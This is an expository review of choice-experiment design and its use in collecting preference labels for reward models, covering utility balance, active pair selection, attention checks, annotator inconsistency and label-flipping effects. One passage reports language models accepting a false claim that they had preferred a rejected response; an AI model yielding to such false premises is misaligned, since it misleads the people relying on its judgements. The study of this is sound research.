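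Efficient designs tend to make options differ on as many attributes as possible. But in a Dutch experiment on health states, giving the options the same level on some attributes (level overlap) made people's choices more consistent.

Real surveys have too many possible pairs to check every combination of them, so designers use search algorithms. For example, *Using Discrete Choice Experiments with duration to model EQ-5D-5L health state preferences* (Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues, 2017) describes health by five dimensions with five levels each, plus one of six lengths of life. This makes 18,750 profiles and, counting both orders, more than 350 million pairs. Each design in the study used 120 of them. A common algorithm starts with a random design, changes one attribute level at a time, and keeps each change that improves the design. Because this can get stuck on a mediocre design, Danthurebandara,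 Yu and Vandebroek ran it 1,500 times from different starting points in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*.

The assumed preferences can also be wrong. Golek (2005), in *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments*, found that the harm from wrong assumptions varies widely, depending on how far they are from the true preferences. One safeguard is to average a design's performance over many possible sets of weights, as Danthurebandara's team did with 2,000 random draws. Another is to test the design on a few people first. Bliemer and Rose (2021), in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, place a pilot study between choosing the design strategy and running the main survey, so designers can use its results to correct their assumptions.

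### Why the formula favours evenly matched options

The term p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. So if two pairs have the same differences between features and the same scale, the more evenly matched pair provides more information. This is the argument for utility balance, which Golek lists with minimal level overlap among the desired characteristics of an optimal design.

The argument is weaker when the designer can also change the differences between features. With a single attribute, widening the gap between two options makes the choice more predictable, which reduces the information, but it also increases Δx, which adds information. The increase in Δx matters more at first, so the information rises until about 92% of people would choose the better option. In designs with several attributes, the best split is usually more even, because an option can be better on one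 attribute and worse on another. Mulhern and colleagues aimed for a 70–30 split in one of their designs, citing earlier work on optimal splits.

The formula also depends on the square of the scale. Take three pairs with equal feature differences:

| Pair | Scale | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in value | 1 | 0.250 |
| One option better by 1 unit | 1 | 0.197 |
| Equal in value | 0.5 | 0.063 |

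At a constant scale, the balanced pair provides the most information of the three. If people answer balanced pairs at half the usual scale, the balanced pair provides less than a third as much information as the pair with a clear favourite. A drop in scale of only about 11% is enough to cancel the balanced pair's advantage.

Noise affects how much the analyst can learn from a balanced pair, even though the predicted split is 50–50 at any scale. The analyst learns from how far the actual split departs from what the assumed weights predict. If patients care slightly more about drugs than the designer assumed, the clinic with drugs will attract somewhat more than half of them. When answers are noisy, the same difference in preferences barely moves the split.

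### Efficient designs in real surveys

Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested whether statistical efficiency has a drawback. They ran 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. As efficiency rose, people's answers became less consistent, regardless of the number of attributes. The effect remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences in people's preferences.

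Efficient designs can still be better overall despite this finding. Information is roughly proportional to the square of the scale, so a design that is twice as efficient on paper gives more information unless it lowers the scale by more than about 29%. But a designer who ignores the drop in scale will expect more precision than the survey delivers.

Difficult designs may also change how people choose. In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people answered eight pairs from a fully efficient design, which used only the top and bottom levels of each attribute. They also answered four pairs from a less efficient design, in which most attributes had intermediate levels too. In the efficient design, 60% of people based all eight choices on a single attribute, usually by picking the cheapest plan. A third of these people broke their rule at least once in the less efficient design.

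The researchers suspected that the efficient design had pushed people into a shortcut, picking the cheaper plan without weighing the other attributes. But some people may have weighed every attribute and cared a great deal about cost. When one plan costs the maximum and the other the minimum, such a person could pick the cheaper plan each time, yet might pay for better care if the price gap were smaller. The results fit both explanations, but either way the efficient design revealed little about what these people thought of the other attributes.

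Mulhern and colleagues compared three designs with 2,002 members of the British public, each of whom answered ten pairs. One efficient design assumed zero weights, and another used weights from an earlier study, which should have made it more precise. For the third, they picked pairs of health states, then set how long each state would last so that the earlier weights predicted a 70–30 split. They came within four percentage points of that target for 111 of the 120 pairs.

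More severe health problems should receive lower values, and the estimates from the design with informed weights followed this order least well. Those from the zero-weight design were more logically ordered, and those from the 70–30 design were properly ordered. People's choices suggested that the informed design may have contained more difficult pairs, which fits the warning about utility balance. But the designs differed in other ways, including how many pairs had health states that lasted for different lengths of time (69 with zero weights, 86 with informed weights and 100 in the 70–30 design). This could also have affected how well people's answers separated the levels.

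Not every comparison finds a problem. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial by Kinter and colleagues that compared a D-efficient design with an orthogonal one, in which attributes vary independently of each other, among patients with schizophrenia. An overall test found no difference between the estimated weights. If one design had made answers much less consistent, its weights should have been smaller, so the result is evidence against a severe effect in that survey, though a single overall test can miss a modest one.

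The 44 experiments are the strongest of this evidence because they varied efficiency systematically. Based on them, a more efficient design is likely enough to make people's answers less consistent that designers should plan for it. The size of the loss probably depends on the topic and on how the design achieves its efficiency.

### Designs that allow for noise

If noise depends on the task, a designer can account for that when choosing pairs. Danthurebandara and colleagues let the scale vary with entropy, the measure of how hard a choice is to predict, and searched for designs that were efficient under that model. In simulations with 100 respondents each, across eight settings, these designs produced estimates with 20% to 36% less error than ordinary efficient designs did.

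The simulated respondents behaved exactly as the designer had assumed, so the gain is close to a best case. Their choices also weren't especially noisy on balanced pairs. Following Swait and Adamowicz, Danthurebandara's team assumed that noise peaks at intermediate entropy. The team's average values imply a scale slightly above 1 for a perfectly balanced pair, and between 0.72 and 0.86 when about 90% of people would choose the same option. These values give a designer no reason to avoid balanced pairs.

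They also tried a version in which noise rises steadily with entropy, so that a task with three equally good options had a third of the scale of one with an obvious winner. When noise rose steadily or nearly so, a design built for a peak in the middle lost an average of 16% in accuracy compared with one built for a steady rise. Designing for a steady rise when noise had a pronounced peak lost more accuracy. They therefore recommend allowing for a peak in every design. A designer with data showing that close pairs are noisier would do better to use those data.

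Simulations in general are a weak basis for advice on which design to use. *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Carson, Louviere and Wasi, 2009) re-examined simulations that had seemed to show which designs researchers should prefer, and found that the conclusions depended heavily on the utility functions used and did not generalise well.

### Easy questions for a robot's user

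Few AI studies have tested ways of choosing pairs by collecting new answers from people. One that did is a robotics paper, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), aimed at teaching a robot a user's preferences, such as how fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles. The user watches two possible movements and picks the better one. The software tracks which preferences remain plausible and uses them to choose the next pair.

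Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, selected the pair whose answer was expected to eliminate the most possibilities. If the ideal speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, the rule might pair 4.9 with 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık's team proved mathematically that the rule has a deeper flaw. It scores a pair only by how close the predicted split of answers is to 50–50. Two identical movements always have a predicted 50–50 split, so they get the highest possible score even though the answer gives no information. The rule had worked in practice only because the search usually failed to find such pairs.

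The proposed replacement, information gain, separates two reasons why an answer may be hard to predict:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the person's preferences were known

The first term is high when the software doesn't know what the user wants. The second is high when even the user could go either way. Take three pairs for which the software expects a 50–50 split, so that the first term is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin:

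- If half of the plausible users would certainly pick A and the other half B, the second term is zero and the answer provides a full bit of information.
- If every user would pick their own favourite only 80% of the time, the second term is 0.72 and the answer provides 0.28 bits.
- If the movements are identical, the second term is 1 and the answer provides nothing.

Fifteen people tested the rules in simulations of driving and of throwing objects into baskets, and 12 people tested them with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions selected by each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had selected each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart, and in the two simulations it produced significantly more of these than information gain did. Participants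 in the simulations also preferred the behaviour that the software learned from the information-gain questions.

The last result matters most because it concerns what the robot learned as well as how the questions felt. But it doesn't show that people were more accurate on the easier questions. Bıyık and colleagues counted wrong answers only for simulated users, whose answers followed the ordinary logit with a constant scale. These users made more mistakes on close pairs because the values were close, not because close pairs confused them. Close pairs might also confuse real people, which would give information gain an additional advantage that the study didn't measure.

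The method has two other options that could be useful to survey designers. Each question can carry a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the software stops asking when no remaining question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty. The penalty can also be set to favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature, much like level overlap. Bıyık's team tested both options only on simulated users.

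### Selecting pairs for language models

Text has no table of attributes, so in *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) take the attributes to be the numbers from which a reward model calculates its score. They can then build an information matrix in the usual way.

In each round, the software draws 500 prompts, forms 45 pairs from the ten responses to each, and keeps a random 20,000 pairs as candidates. The current reward model predicts p for every candidate. The software then selects pairs that approximately maximise the determinant, sends them for labelling, and retrains the reward model.

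The researchers compared eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets. Selecting by the determinant gave better and more stable results than the alternatives. One alternative picked the pairs with predictions closest to 50–50, which is utility balance without regard for the features. Another picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should compare varied responses with moderate differences in reward, noting that a match between a chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

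Existing reward models supplied the labels instead of people, which makes one of the findings especially hard to interpret. Selection worked better when the software could also choose pairs of responses to different prompts. A reward model scores each response separately, so these pairs are no harder for it to label. But a person might have to decide whether a cooking tip is better than an explanation of tax law, and annotators might well find such comparisons confusing.

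Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for closer pairs. Their goal is to predict which response in each pair people prefer, and near-ties are where that is least certain. They therefore score each pair by

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated difference

Suppose the estimated difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2. The first response is almost certainly better despite the wide margin, and the score is −1. For another pair, the estimated difference is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The margin is narrower, but either response could be better, and the score is 0.3. A rule that targets the widest margin would select the first pair, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second.

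The saving can be large in theory. With 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1, the required number of answers is on the order of 10,000 under the widest-margin rule and 200 under Zhao and Jun's rule, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In tests on Anthropic's HH dataset, their rule also predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives. Those tests used only human answers already in the dataset, and Zhao and Jun note that the recorded preference for each pair is fixed.

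Their goal gives all errors equal weight. Using only answers about that pair, it takes about 1,500 answers to show which response is better in a pair with a difference of 0.1 at a scale of 1, and about 6,100 if the scale is half as large for close pairs. Yet users lose very little if a reward model ranks this pair wrongly, because the responses are almost equally good.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) instead selects pairs by their expected effect on the finished language model. Its rule minimises a weighted sum of the expected errors in the estimated preferences, giving more weight to errors that would change what the model writes. The rule selects all the pairs before anyone has judged them, which suits developers who send annotators large batches. Its version of the information matrix leaves out p(1 − p), so it does not directly favour evenly matched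 responses.

Han and colleagues tested the rule in three ways, without collecting any new human answers. In the first test, a program generated the preferences. In the second, GPT-2-large learned from 175 comparisons to write film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. The third used existing human answers from Anthropic's HH dataset and trained models on 50% or 60% of its 160,800 pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, models trained on pairs the rule selected won more often than models trained on the same number of arbitrarily chosen pairs.

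A developer can also choose who answers. Zhao and Jun describe a 2024 method, dual active learning, that uses D-optimal design to select pairs and annotators together, allowing for differences in expertise. If a doctor judges a close pair of medical answers at scale s = 1 and a layperson at s = 0.5, the doctor's answer provides four times as much information. If both judge a pair of jokes at the same scale, the developer can save the doctor's time. A developer cannot test such a rule on stored data with one answer per pair, because the data don't record what a different annotator would have chosen.

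### What stored and simulated answers leave out

Reusing answers is a sensible way to compare selection rules because it is cheap and researchers can test every rule on the same data many times. The results show that some pairs are more useful for training than others, provided that people's answers don't depend on how the developer selected the pairs.

Tests on old answers cannot check that condition, because the stored answer stays the same whichever rule selects the pair. Annotators for the HH dataset judged each close pair among whatever other pairs they happened to see that day. Their answers reflect any difficulty they had with that pair, so stored human labels do include some of the noise from close comparisons. But they don't show what happens when a rule fills the whole session with close pairs, which might make annotators tire sooner, start deciding by length, or stop reading carefully.

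Labels from a reward model or a formula leave out even more. A program can simulate noise, but its labels are as reliable for the thousandth pair as for the first unless the researchers also simulate a decline.

A drop in annotators' scale could make a selection rule worse than random choice. Suppose a rule selects close pairs that provide 40% more information per answer than random pairs when the scale is the same. If a session full of close pairs lowers annotators' scale by 20%, each answer provides about 0.64 times the expected information. The selected pairs then provide 0.64 × 1.4, or about 0.90, times as much information per answer as random pairs. A test with stored answers would still show the 40% advantage.

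Bıyık's study collected new answers but mixed questions from both rules in one session, so it couldn't measure this effect either. Researchers could test for it better by randomly assigning annotators to sessions of either selected or random pairs, with some pairs appearing in both. If the selection rule makes people less careful, annotators in the selected-pair sessions should answer the shared pairs less consistently. Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's answers from the same amount of annotator time and compare the results.

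### What hard pairs can teach

Developers need to include some hard pairs, even if these produce noisier answers. Suppose every training pair contrasts a clear, accurate response with a confused, inaccurate one. Annotators will answer consistently, but the reward model won't learn how much people value clarity compared with accuracy, however many such pairs it is trained on. Similarly, asking twice about the clinic that was better in both respects revealed nothing about drugs and distance separately. To find out how people weigh clarity against accuracy, a developer has to ask them to choose between a clear response with an error and a clumsy one without. That choice is hard because each response is better in one way.

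Hard pairs of this kind become more important as language models improve. When a model rarely writes nonsense, a reward model that can only detect nonsense is of little use for training it further. The reward model has to distinguish between responses that are all fairly good.

Other pairs are hard because the responses are almost the same, like speeds of 4.9 and 5.1. If two responses are equally good overall but differ by a full unit on each of two features, the information matrix shows that an answer provides 0.25 units of information about each weight at a scale of 1. If they differ by only a tenth of a unit, it provides 0.0025, a hundredth as much. Selecting pairs only because their predictions are near 50–50 doesn't distinguish the two kinds. A developer can avoid many of the useless pairs by first removing near-duplicates, except those that differ in one important detail, such as a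 corrected date, which annotators can judge easily if they notice it.

For pairs with real trade-offs, the 70–30 target from the health survey is a reasonable starting point. At the same scale and with the same feature differences, a 70–30 pair provides 84% as much information as a 50–50 pair, so it provides more information if the scale is more than about 8% lower for 50–50 pairs. The 70–30 target also produces fewer nearly random labels, which can mislead a reward model.

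Aiming for a particular split in annotators' answers depends on the reward model's predictions, though, and an untrained model predicts close to 50–50 for nearly every pair. At that stage, an even prediction may reflect only the lack of training, and annotators may find the choice obvious. It makes more sense to start with varied pairs and aim for a particular split only once the model can predict answers to new pairs.

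## Checking answers with repeated, altered and obvious questions

Carefully chosen pairs are of little use if annotators don't read them. Survey designers have the same problem, and many add questions to test respondents. They can't check answers against a person's true preferences, but they can repeat a question, reword it, or include one with an obvious answer.

### Three checks in a health survey

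Gisbert, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, asked 631 patients in five European countries to choose between treatments for ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Each task compared two treatments on six attributes, such as the chance of remission and the risk of cancer. Besides ten ordinary tasks, every patient answered three extra ones:

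- A practice task introduced the format. This mainly prevents confusion, and detects it only if the designers study how people answered.
- A repeated task showed an earlier choice again. This measures how stable an answer is, but someone who misreads an attribute the same way both times will pass.
- A dominance task offered one treatment that was clearly better. This catches people who click at random or read a scale backwards. People who look at only one attribute will usually pass, because the better treatment wins on that attribute too.

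The position of a check also matters. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* repeated the fifth task as the second-to-last one and put the dominance task at the end. A dominance task there tests whether people are still paying attention when they finish, but can't show whether they understood the first few questions.

In the colitis survey, 545 patients (86.4%) gave the same answer to the repeated task and 598 (94.8%) chose the better treatment in the dominance task. Gisbert and colleagues compare this with two other recent surveys, in which 70% and 74% passed the repeated task, and 78% and 85% passed the dominance task.

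Many people can pass a check by guessing, because someone who guesses between two options passes either check half the time. Thirty-three patients failed the dominance task. If they were all guessing, about 33 others probably guessed and passed, which makes 66 guessers. About 33 of those 66 would also fail the repeat. But 86 patients failed it, so the other 53 would be attentive people who changed their minds about a close decision. Removing everyone who failed the repeat would therefore discard 53 attentive patients and keep 33 guessers. This estimate assumes that guessers guess throughout and that everyone else gets the dominance task right, but it shows that a single repeated question is weak evidence about any one person.

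Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested both checks in four new surveys and concluded that they are unreliable. How well the checks worked depended on the number of options, the number of checks, and the kind of bad answering they were meant to catch. For instance, someone who always picks the left-hand option will pass any repeat that keeps the options in the same places. The checks also take the place of questions that could have measured preferences.

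A statistical test that needs no extra tasks did considerably better in all but one scenario. It uses the root likelihood, or RLH, which is a kind of average of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to a person's choices. If the model gave three of those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the RLH for them is the cube root of their product, about 0.76. People who guess tend to get a low RLH because their answers are hard to predict. The same calculation would work on existing AI feedback, but only with a model that allows preferences to differ between people. Otherwise, someone with unusual preferences would look like a guesser.

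### Why people fail, and what deleting them does

Health researchers have often dropped respondents whose answers looked irrational. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommended caution because this reduces statistical power, may discard real preferences, and may leave a sample that no longer resembles the population. They argued that researchers may be too quick to call an answer irrational, not that every answer is rational.

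Deleting inconsistent respondents risks changing the makeup of the sample. In the Finnish survey of carers' lives, people with degrees answered more consistently than people without. Deleting the least consistent respondents would probably have left too many graduates and given their preferences too much weight in the results.

Random utility theory also predicts some failures, since even attentive people don't always make the same choice again between options they value almost equally. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on survey design, notes that an inconsistent answer to a repeated question does not violate the theory. It adds that researchers have no agreed way of handling people who fail these checks.

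In a 2009 study, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle asked respondents to think aloud during a choice experiment to find out why people give odd answers. The reasons some people gave made sense even though they had failed the standard tests of rationality. Some had picked an apparently worse option because they inferred something the question didn't mention, such as that a more expensive medical test must be better. Others seemed to decide by a single attribute because they cared about it a great deal, rather than to save effort.

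One unemployed respondent, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), worried at first about a cost of £48, but as the questions went on, "the cost was coming out of the equation". If an early task had been repeated at the end, this person might well have answered it differently, and a researcher would have recorded a failure even though the cause was a change in priorities rather than carelessness.

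Some researchers therefore keep people who fail. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students in each of four professions chose an option that was worse in every respect. The researchers kept them because they might have been following legitimate decision rules. One nursing student always decided by the quality of the facility, and the researchers got much the same results with and without that student. Running the analysis both ways is sensible for AI developers too, since it shows whether excluding someone changes the results.

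### Repeated and reworded items in AI feedback

Hidden repeats can measure drift in an annotator's standards, and flipped pairs can measure position effects. Ghafouri and colleagues asked more broadly whether annotators have stable preferences at all. They looked for repeats and near-repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, while most feedback used to train reward models consists of choices between two.

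To find similar items, they used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning that two prompts are the same. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't. They called two scores from the same person inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

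| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

These rates exaggerate how often people contradict themselves. Pairs in PRISM were matched by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same response. In the rest, people were mostly scoring two different answers to the same question, and those scores should differ if one answer is better. The much higher PRISM rate in the paper's appendix, 55% of 43,933 pairs, probably has the same problem.

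The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. Its 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. For example, a request for a graphic account of animal abuse should get a higher rating than a milder version. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, annotators had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

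The other three pairs are a better test because they ask for the same thing in different words.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

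In 17% of cases across these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Large differences were about as common for the app prompts as for the reactor prompts, but they need different remedies. For the app, the averages were almost equal, so the individual changes cancelled out like noise. For the reactor, one wording raised the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would have measured that bias more precisely without removing it. Three pairs of prompts are too few to tell how often wording matters in general.

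In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

- In 25 cases, they saw no plausible basis for a preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
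- In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive, or the other way round.
- In four, the annotator had apparently misunderstood the task or not read the response. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 once and 1 another time.
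- In one, the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

The 44 cases can't show how common any of these problems is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences and left out everyone who gave similar scores twice. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of what people can have preferences about. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistency about greetings and similar small talk as the absence of a preference.

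Ratings may also be less stable than choices, because a change in someone's standards largely cancels out when they compare two responses. To apply these findings to reward models, researchers would need to ask people about the same pairs of responses again and compare their choices.

### Which harm ratings disappear

The study's most striking result, that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of harm prompts, rests on a different measure. Instead of comparing repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated this for each annotator and theme:

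inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, while one near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how widely their ratings vary.

Checking whether an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme is a questionable test of consistency, because those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from how a school records grades to how to stalk someone. A careful annotator might rate them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. Someone who reacts to the subject without reading the details might rate all five about 80, and would look much more consistent.

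Annotators with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings on average (a strong correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive. But the same pattern could appear if some people treat everything on a sensitive theme as dangerous while others distinguish between mild and serious requests. Removing the second group would make the data stricter and possibly less accurate.

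On average, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different majority verdict than panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, but panels from the less consistent half also did so on 11. Some close verdicts will change whenever a developer replaces the annotators, so the fair comparison is with a randomly chosen half, which the paper doesn't report. The researchers also say that nobody knows yet whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves a reward model.

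Age, education, politics and the other characteristics the researchers examined explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't avoid the need for such measures by recruiting particular kinds of people.

### When someone changes the answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when their recorded choice is wrong. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. After ten of the 20 choices, they were shown one response on a new page, told they had chosen it as better, and asked why. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

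People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

AI raters sorted the explanations that people gave after a swap, and Wu's team then checked the results.

| What the person wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
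| That they hadn't chosen this response | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Something too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on written reasons. One participant had picked an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. People can evidently write a plausible defence of a choice they never made, so a justification written afterwards is weak evidence that the recorded choice is correct.

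The experiment provides much less evidence about the first choice. People made that choice with both responses in front of them, before any swap. They may have had good reasons for it and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. In 34.5% of cases, their explanations still matched the original choice. Some people may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of them and nine described them afterwards without having objected. To test the first choice, researchers would have to show the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work.

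Many of the pairs also seem to have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than by chance. Someone who thinks two responses are about equally good can easily defend either one. The page also made swaps harder to notice because it showed only one response, whereas Wu points out that professional platforms often show both.

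Nobody secretly swaps responses in ordinary feedback work, so 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. But software can reverse a label by mistake. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found it only by inspecting the data months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If a bug reversed every label, the two answers to a repeated pair would still match, but an obvious pair would expose the bug because the clearly worse response would keep winning.

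AI judges don't fully solve this problem either. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Some models did much worse when they had given only a choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time in that case, compared with 1.5% when its reasoning was present.

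### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also deliberately reversed labels in the HH dataset and trained two reward models on the results, a small one with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one on average, and accuracy, which is how often the preferred response scores higher.

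The small model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 32.6% were wrong. The small model's accuracy barely changed until a large share of the labels were wrong.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The logit explains why the two measures differ. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, which means a gap in scores of 1.39. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, the share for A drops to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the gap nearly halves to 0.75. A still scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. Random reversals remove the gap completely only when they affect 50% of the labels.

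A uniformly smaller gap is fairly harmless, since a developer can compensate by lowering the penalty for moving away from the original language model. However, reversing 10% of the labels also changed the verdict on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell only slightly because most of these changes offset one another; about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

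Errors on close pairs did the most damage. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while doing so on the clearest pairs left most of it intact. In the small model, reversing the closest pairs changed 40% of the verdicts, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs.

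Wu's test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty because it reversed every label in the chosen group. Annotators who can't decide and pick at random will be right about half the time. If they guessed on the closest 30% of pairs, around 15% of all labels would be wrong, and these would be mixed with correct ones. A shared bias towards long or confident responses is closer to Wu's test, because it can push many close choices the same way.

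### Excluding, weighting or rewriting

A developer who finds failed checks can exclude the annotators, give their answers less weight, or change the question.

Exclusion is the simplest. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a version for chatbot users, whom a company can't easily ask to answer the same question twice. They give each user an attentiveness level, η:

P(A over B) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

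Here p is the share of the whole population that prefers A. A user with η = 0 picks at random, and one with η = 1 picks A with probability p. To estimate η, the company generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive users pick the stronger model's response 74% of the time, someone who picks it in only 26 of 50 comparisons is probably not paying much attention.

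Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Removing the least attentive 20% raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by one to six percentage points in their four main tests. Stricter cut-offs eventually made the results worse because too little data remained. When both responses came from the same model, the method couldn't distinguish attentive users from careless ones and brought no improvement.

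The simulated users all shared the same taste, because a single reward model determined which response an attentive user would pick. A real user may pay close attention and still often pick the weaker model's response, perhaps because it is shorter, but the method would rate that user as inattentive. Excluding such users would repeat the mistake that Lancsar and Louviere warned about, and the trained model would learn less about what these users want.

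Weighting keeps everyone. In the logit, each annotator can have their own scale instead of sharing a single one. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1 unit, but the developer doesn't know which. Ana has a scale of 2, so she would pick the better response 88% of the time. Ben and Carl have a scale of 0.5 and would pick it 62% of the time. Ana chooses A, and the other two choose B. With a difference of 1 unit, each vote changes the logarithm of the odds by the voter's scale:

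2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1

The odds are therefore about 2.7 to 1 that A is better, a probability of 73%. A simple majority vote would have picked B. Excluding Ben and Carl would still favor A, but would overstate the probability at 88%. If five more people like them also chose B, the sum would be −1.5 and the probability that B is better would be 82%, but a developer who excluded all seven would still put the probability that A is better at 88%.

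Ghafouri and colleagues suggest another kind of weighting, which multiplies each annotator's contribution to the training objective by a reliability score. This reduces the influence of noisy answers but doesn't correct them. If a response is better by 1 unit, someone with a scale of 1 picks it 73% of the time and someone with a scale of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Giving the second person half the weight makes the weighted average 69%, from which a standard reward model would estimate a difference of only 0.82. A model with a separate scale for each person recovers the full 1-unit difference from both people's answers.

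Estimates of the scales are rough when based on a few repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator agrees with their own earlier answer 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 repeats and about eight with 100. With fewer than 100 repeats, it is safer to pull each annotator's estimate towards the average than to use it unadjusted.

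Repeated questions can distinguish people who answer unreliably from people with different tastes, which estimating the scales from disagreement alone may not do. A model with a single score for everybody will give a low scale to someone who consistently prefers short answers, because it can't predict that person's choices. Repeats would show that the person is reliable.

Neither weighting nor exclusion helps when the question itself is flawed. If most annotators react more strongly to one wording of a reactor prompt than to another, reducing the weight of a few of them does not remove the effect. Survey designers try to find such problems before they collect the main data. Gisbert and colleagues had 25 patients think aloud as they worked through a draft of the colitis survey, then rewrote definitions and improved the illustrations. The colorectal cancer survey included a short lesson and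 a quiz because its designers had found that people misunderstood the accuracy rates of screening tests.

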